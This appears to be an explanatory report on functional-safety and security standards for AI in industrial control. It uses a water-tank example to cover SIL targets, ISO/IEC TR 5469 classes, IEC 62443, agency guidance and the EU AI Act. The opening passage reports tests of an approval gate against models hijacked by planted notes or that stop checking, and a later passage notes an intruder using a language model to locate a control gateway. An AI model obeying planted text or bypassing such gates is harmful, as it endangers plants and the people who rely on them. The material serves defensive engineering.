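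A script that never used the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was required, although it then released no power either, because it never asked for approval. A mandatory gate is therefore most useful against a model that has stopped checking, perhaps after an update or because of a planted note. Requiring the gate reduced safe power by about 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet. Xia tested only one family of models, with 50 cases in each condition and planted text that did not adapt to the models' behaviour, so the optional gate may not work as well with other models or against more persistent attackers.

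## Certification rules and official guidance

Xia's independent-evidence gate approved about 3% of unsafe requests in simulation, before the attacker adapted to it. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often unsafe requests arrive and how much damage one would do. Safety standards use both factors to set a failure target. In certification, an assessor confirms that a named version of a product, built by a stated process, meets that target under stated conditions. If the version, process or conditions change, the product needs a new assessment.

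### Failure targets

The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, and grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that a plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 permits a 1% to 10% chance of failure each time the protection is needed. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, reduces the permitted chance of failure by a factor of ten.

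Suppose the tank's float switch develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then lasts about half a year before a test reveals it, so the chance that the switch is broken when the water reaches it is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

which is within the SIL 2 range. If the water reaches the switch once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years.

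If a learned model starts choosing the targets and the water reaches the switch once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 200 years, even though the switch is as reliable as before. To get back to once in 2,000 years, the water company would need a SIL 3 switch. An uncertified model outside the safety system can therefore use up the margin that the certified switch provided.

The calculation also assumes that demands and faults coincide only by chance, but an attacker can disable the switch and then raise the water level while it is disabled.

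### Where IEC 61508 expects a written program

Software does not wear out, unlike hardware, whose rate of wear engineers can measure. A programming mistake stays in the program until somebody corrects it, so IEC 61508 mainly regulates how people develop the software. The draft third edition of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has separate requirements for specifying the safety functions, writing code, testing each module, and modifying and verifying the result.

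These steps suit a PLC program that cuts the pump's power at 3.5 metres. An engineer can write down that rule, identify the few lines of code that implement it, test them alone and retest them after a change. A neural network trained on plant data may have no complete specification. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so there is no separate module to test, and retraining can change all the weights at once.

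The edition in force dates from 2010. One of its tables lists artificial intelligence for fault correction (software that works out how to respond to a fault) as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A "not recommended" rating is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique and justify the choice to the assessor. The table entry also offers little guidance on a model that picks setpoints during normal operation.

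The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A catalogue entry for IEC's 2026 text of Part 1 lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The new edition addresses AI, human factors and security, but it sets its own requirements on these topics only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers developers to other documents for the rest.

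### Classes of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most important of those documents for AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. India's adopted version, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has identical text. ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
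- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

A simple linear model whose parameters were chosen by an engineer can be Class I, and so can a learned model if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards. The two-unit network that reproduces the tank's proportional rule would probably qualify as Class I. Deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III. ISO and IEC do not classify language models specifically, but a hosted one would be hard to justify as Class I or II because the plant cannot inspect it or prevent it from changing.

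They also grade how a safety-related system uses the technology. The tank examples here are additions.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A model that cuts the pump's power in place of the float switch |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the switch |
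| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool that helps an engineer write a trip program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A model whose targets change how often water reaches the switch |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of separation and limits | A model on a separate computer that forecasts electricity prices |

For Class III technology, ISO and IEC know of no adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. The ISO and IEC example table allows models to keep learning in service only at level D, because learning moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

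A model's hardware and software libraries can meet existing standards even when its decisions cannot. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508 in which a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to hardware that runs Class III algorithms. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer that runs a model nobody has been able to certify. Under the same draft, IEC 61508 applies to Class II software only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440.

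That document is meant to turn the technical report's advice into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026. Until IEC and ISO finish both documents, an assessor evaluating a Class II component can consult the technical report but has no agreed requirements to check the component against.

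### Security levels in IEC 62443

Developers who follow the new IEC 61508 will have to consider malicious actions in their hazard analysis, but BSI's draft refers them to IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial automation, for security requirements. Under that series, the owner divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs, joined by connections called conduits, and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit.

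Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks that use simple means and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 protect against sophisticated attackers with skills specific to industrial control. On this scale, knowledge of industrial control is a mark of a serious attacker. The Monterrey intruder lacked that knowledge, but a language model identified the gateway to the control system. An owner who chose level 2 because few criminals understand PLCs therefore has reason to reconsider, although the defences at each level remain useful.

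Part 3-3 of the series, from 2013, requires a control system to check the syntax and content of inputs that directly affect the process. The tank's PLC can do this for a target of 1.5 metres, which is a valid number within its limits. Valid content is much less clear for a plain-language work order, which the model reads before the PLC receives anything. A certified gateway would also pass on a harmful target from an authorised sender.

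### The joint guidance of December 2025

The international guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC directly addresses AI in plants, and its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a plant needs it, to establish governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafe measures. Under the second principle, owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job. They should also ask suppliers where a model runs, whether it works without an internet connection, and how to switch it off.

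For oversight, the agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. With an active system, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person can intervene. They also want plants to log each model's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. For the tank, the log would record whether the 1.5 metre value came from an operator or the model.

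The failsafe measures prepare a plant for occasional failures of the model, but they help only if something detects the failure. The plant should set performance limits beyond which it returns to conventional automation or manual control, and its emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the model. If the tank's model exceeded such a limit, for example, the PLC could go back to a fixed target of 2 metres.

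The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, citing unreliability and hallucination. They define safety as functional safety, so the statement clearly covers replacing the float switch with a language model, but it may not cover choosing an overnight target to save electricity, even though a bad choice could leave a hospital without water in the morning.

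The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements, and they note that current AI standards were written mostly for office IT. BP and several technology and security companies, including Cisco and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance. Their involvement may explain why it sets conditions for using AI in plants but rarely advises against using it.

### Permission for a single data point

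*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published in April 2026 with four other American departments and agencies, does not mention AI, but several of its measures suit a model that can write to a control system. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access, even from a user or device already inside the network.

The most useful measure sets read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The tank's model could read the level and demand and write the target, but could not change the 1.5 and 2.5 metre limits, the controller's gain or the alarm settings. CISA and its partners also recommend separating control systems from safety systems, so an intruder who takes over one cannot reach the other. Just-in-time access grants permission only when needed and for a limited time. If the model updates the target once a night, its write permission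 could last ten minutes.

Older equipment may not support such fine control, in which case the agencies suggest placing protection around it. They also recommend multifactor authentication for all privileged access from outside the OT network. A person can confirm a login with a second device, but a cloud model running unattended has no obvious equivalent. Requiring an operator's confirmation would meet the recommendation, but the model could then only advise the operator, not act on its own.

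These permissions limit what a hijacked model can do, but they cannot detect a harmful target within its authority. The document is mainly for American government bodies and creates no general legal duty for water companies.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is law, while safety standards can become binding through contracts, regulators or laws that refer to them. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore (2025), a consultancy, but manufacturers use it widely and often have independent assessors check their products against it.

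As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

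The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, and design it for logging and human oversight. The supplier must also address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs. For critical infrastructure, the supplier can generally do the conformity assessment itself. The plant that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs, and assign competent people to oversee it.

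These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The Act allows AI in safety functions if the supplier meets certain duties, so a supplier could lawfully sell a product that the agencies, in their joint guidance, advise plants not to use.

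### Two ways to use a model on the tank

The table applies the documents' general terms to two hypothetical water companies, because none of the documents discusses a case this specific. One company uses a model that suggests targets to an operator, while the other lets the model set any target between 1.5 and 2.5 metres.

| Rules | Model that suggests targets | Model that writes targets within limits | Left to the water company |
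|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Level C or D, depending on the operator's influence on the safety function | Level C, or D if the limits prevent any effect on the float switch | Listing the hazards and estimating how often the switch will act |
| IEC 62443 | Protect the data sent to the model and the operator's screen | Also protect the route into the PLC and check each value | The target security level |
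| Joint guidance | Use the existing change procedure | Add thresholds, points for human intervention and a fallback | Which choices count as safety decisions |
| Zero-trust guidance | Read permission only | Permission to write one data point, for a limited time | How often to grant it |
| EU AI Act | High-risk only if it counts as a safety component | The same test, with a stronger argument that failure endangers people | Whether its use matches the supplier's stated purpose |

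The operator's approval matters under most of these rules, but it does not guarantee safety. ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that human supervision can add risks. Their example is a driver who takes over from an automated car that is driving cautiously, without realising the road is icy.

The writing model's level depends heavily on the limits placed on its target. With a highest target of 2.5 metres, a bad choice is unlikely to raise the water to the 3.5-metre switch, so the company could argue for level D. Because that argument relies on the limits to protect the plant, they deserve the same care as the switch. But the limits also allow a target of 1.5 metres, which empties the tank during the morning peak. If the company's hazard analysis covers only overflow, the model could be assigned level D even though it can cut off the town's water.

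### Bounded use or exclusion

One argument for permitting bounded use is that it has benefits, such as the savings reported at Aramco's gas plant, where the ordinary safety functions stayed in force. Another is that excluding every model would give up some protection. ISO and IEC think AI may provide new ways to reduce risk, and level C includes models that provide extra protection whose failure is not critical. For example, a learned detector that warned of a stuck level sensor would add to the float switch without replacing it.

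The main argument for excluding models from safety functions is that their reliability is hard to demonstrate. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a component fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, engineers need 299 independent demands without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. They have to test under realistic conditions and start again after each significant update, and a hosted model may change without notice. Even a test run with no failures would not show how often the component fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

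This argument is convincing for language models but weaker for a small frozen network, because engineers may be able to prove by formal verification that the network follows its important rules, instead of relying on tests. Neither argument justifies banning a model that chooses targets within limits while a separate switch protects the tank.

The company can check whether that arrangement still meets its overflow target by counting how often the float switch acts. The calculation for the switch allowed for one demand in ten years. If that rate still held, the chance of two or more demands in the model's first year would be about 1 in 200, so a second demand that year would be a good reason to withdraw the model's write permission and investigate.
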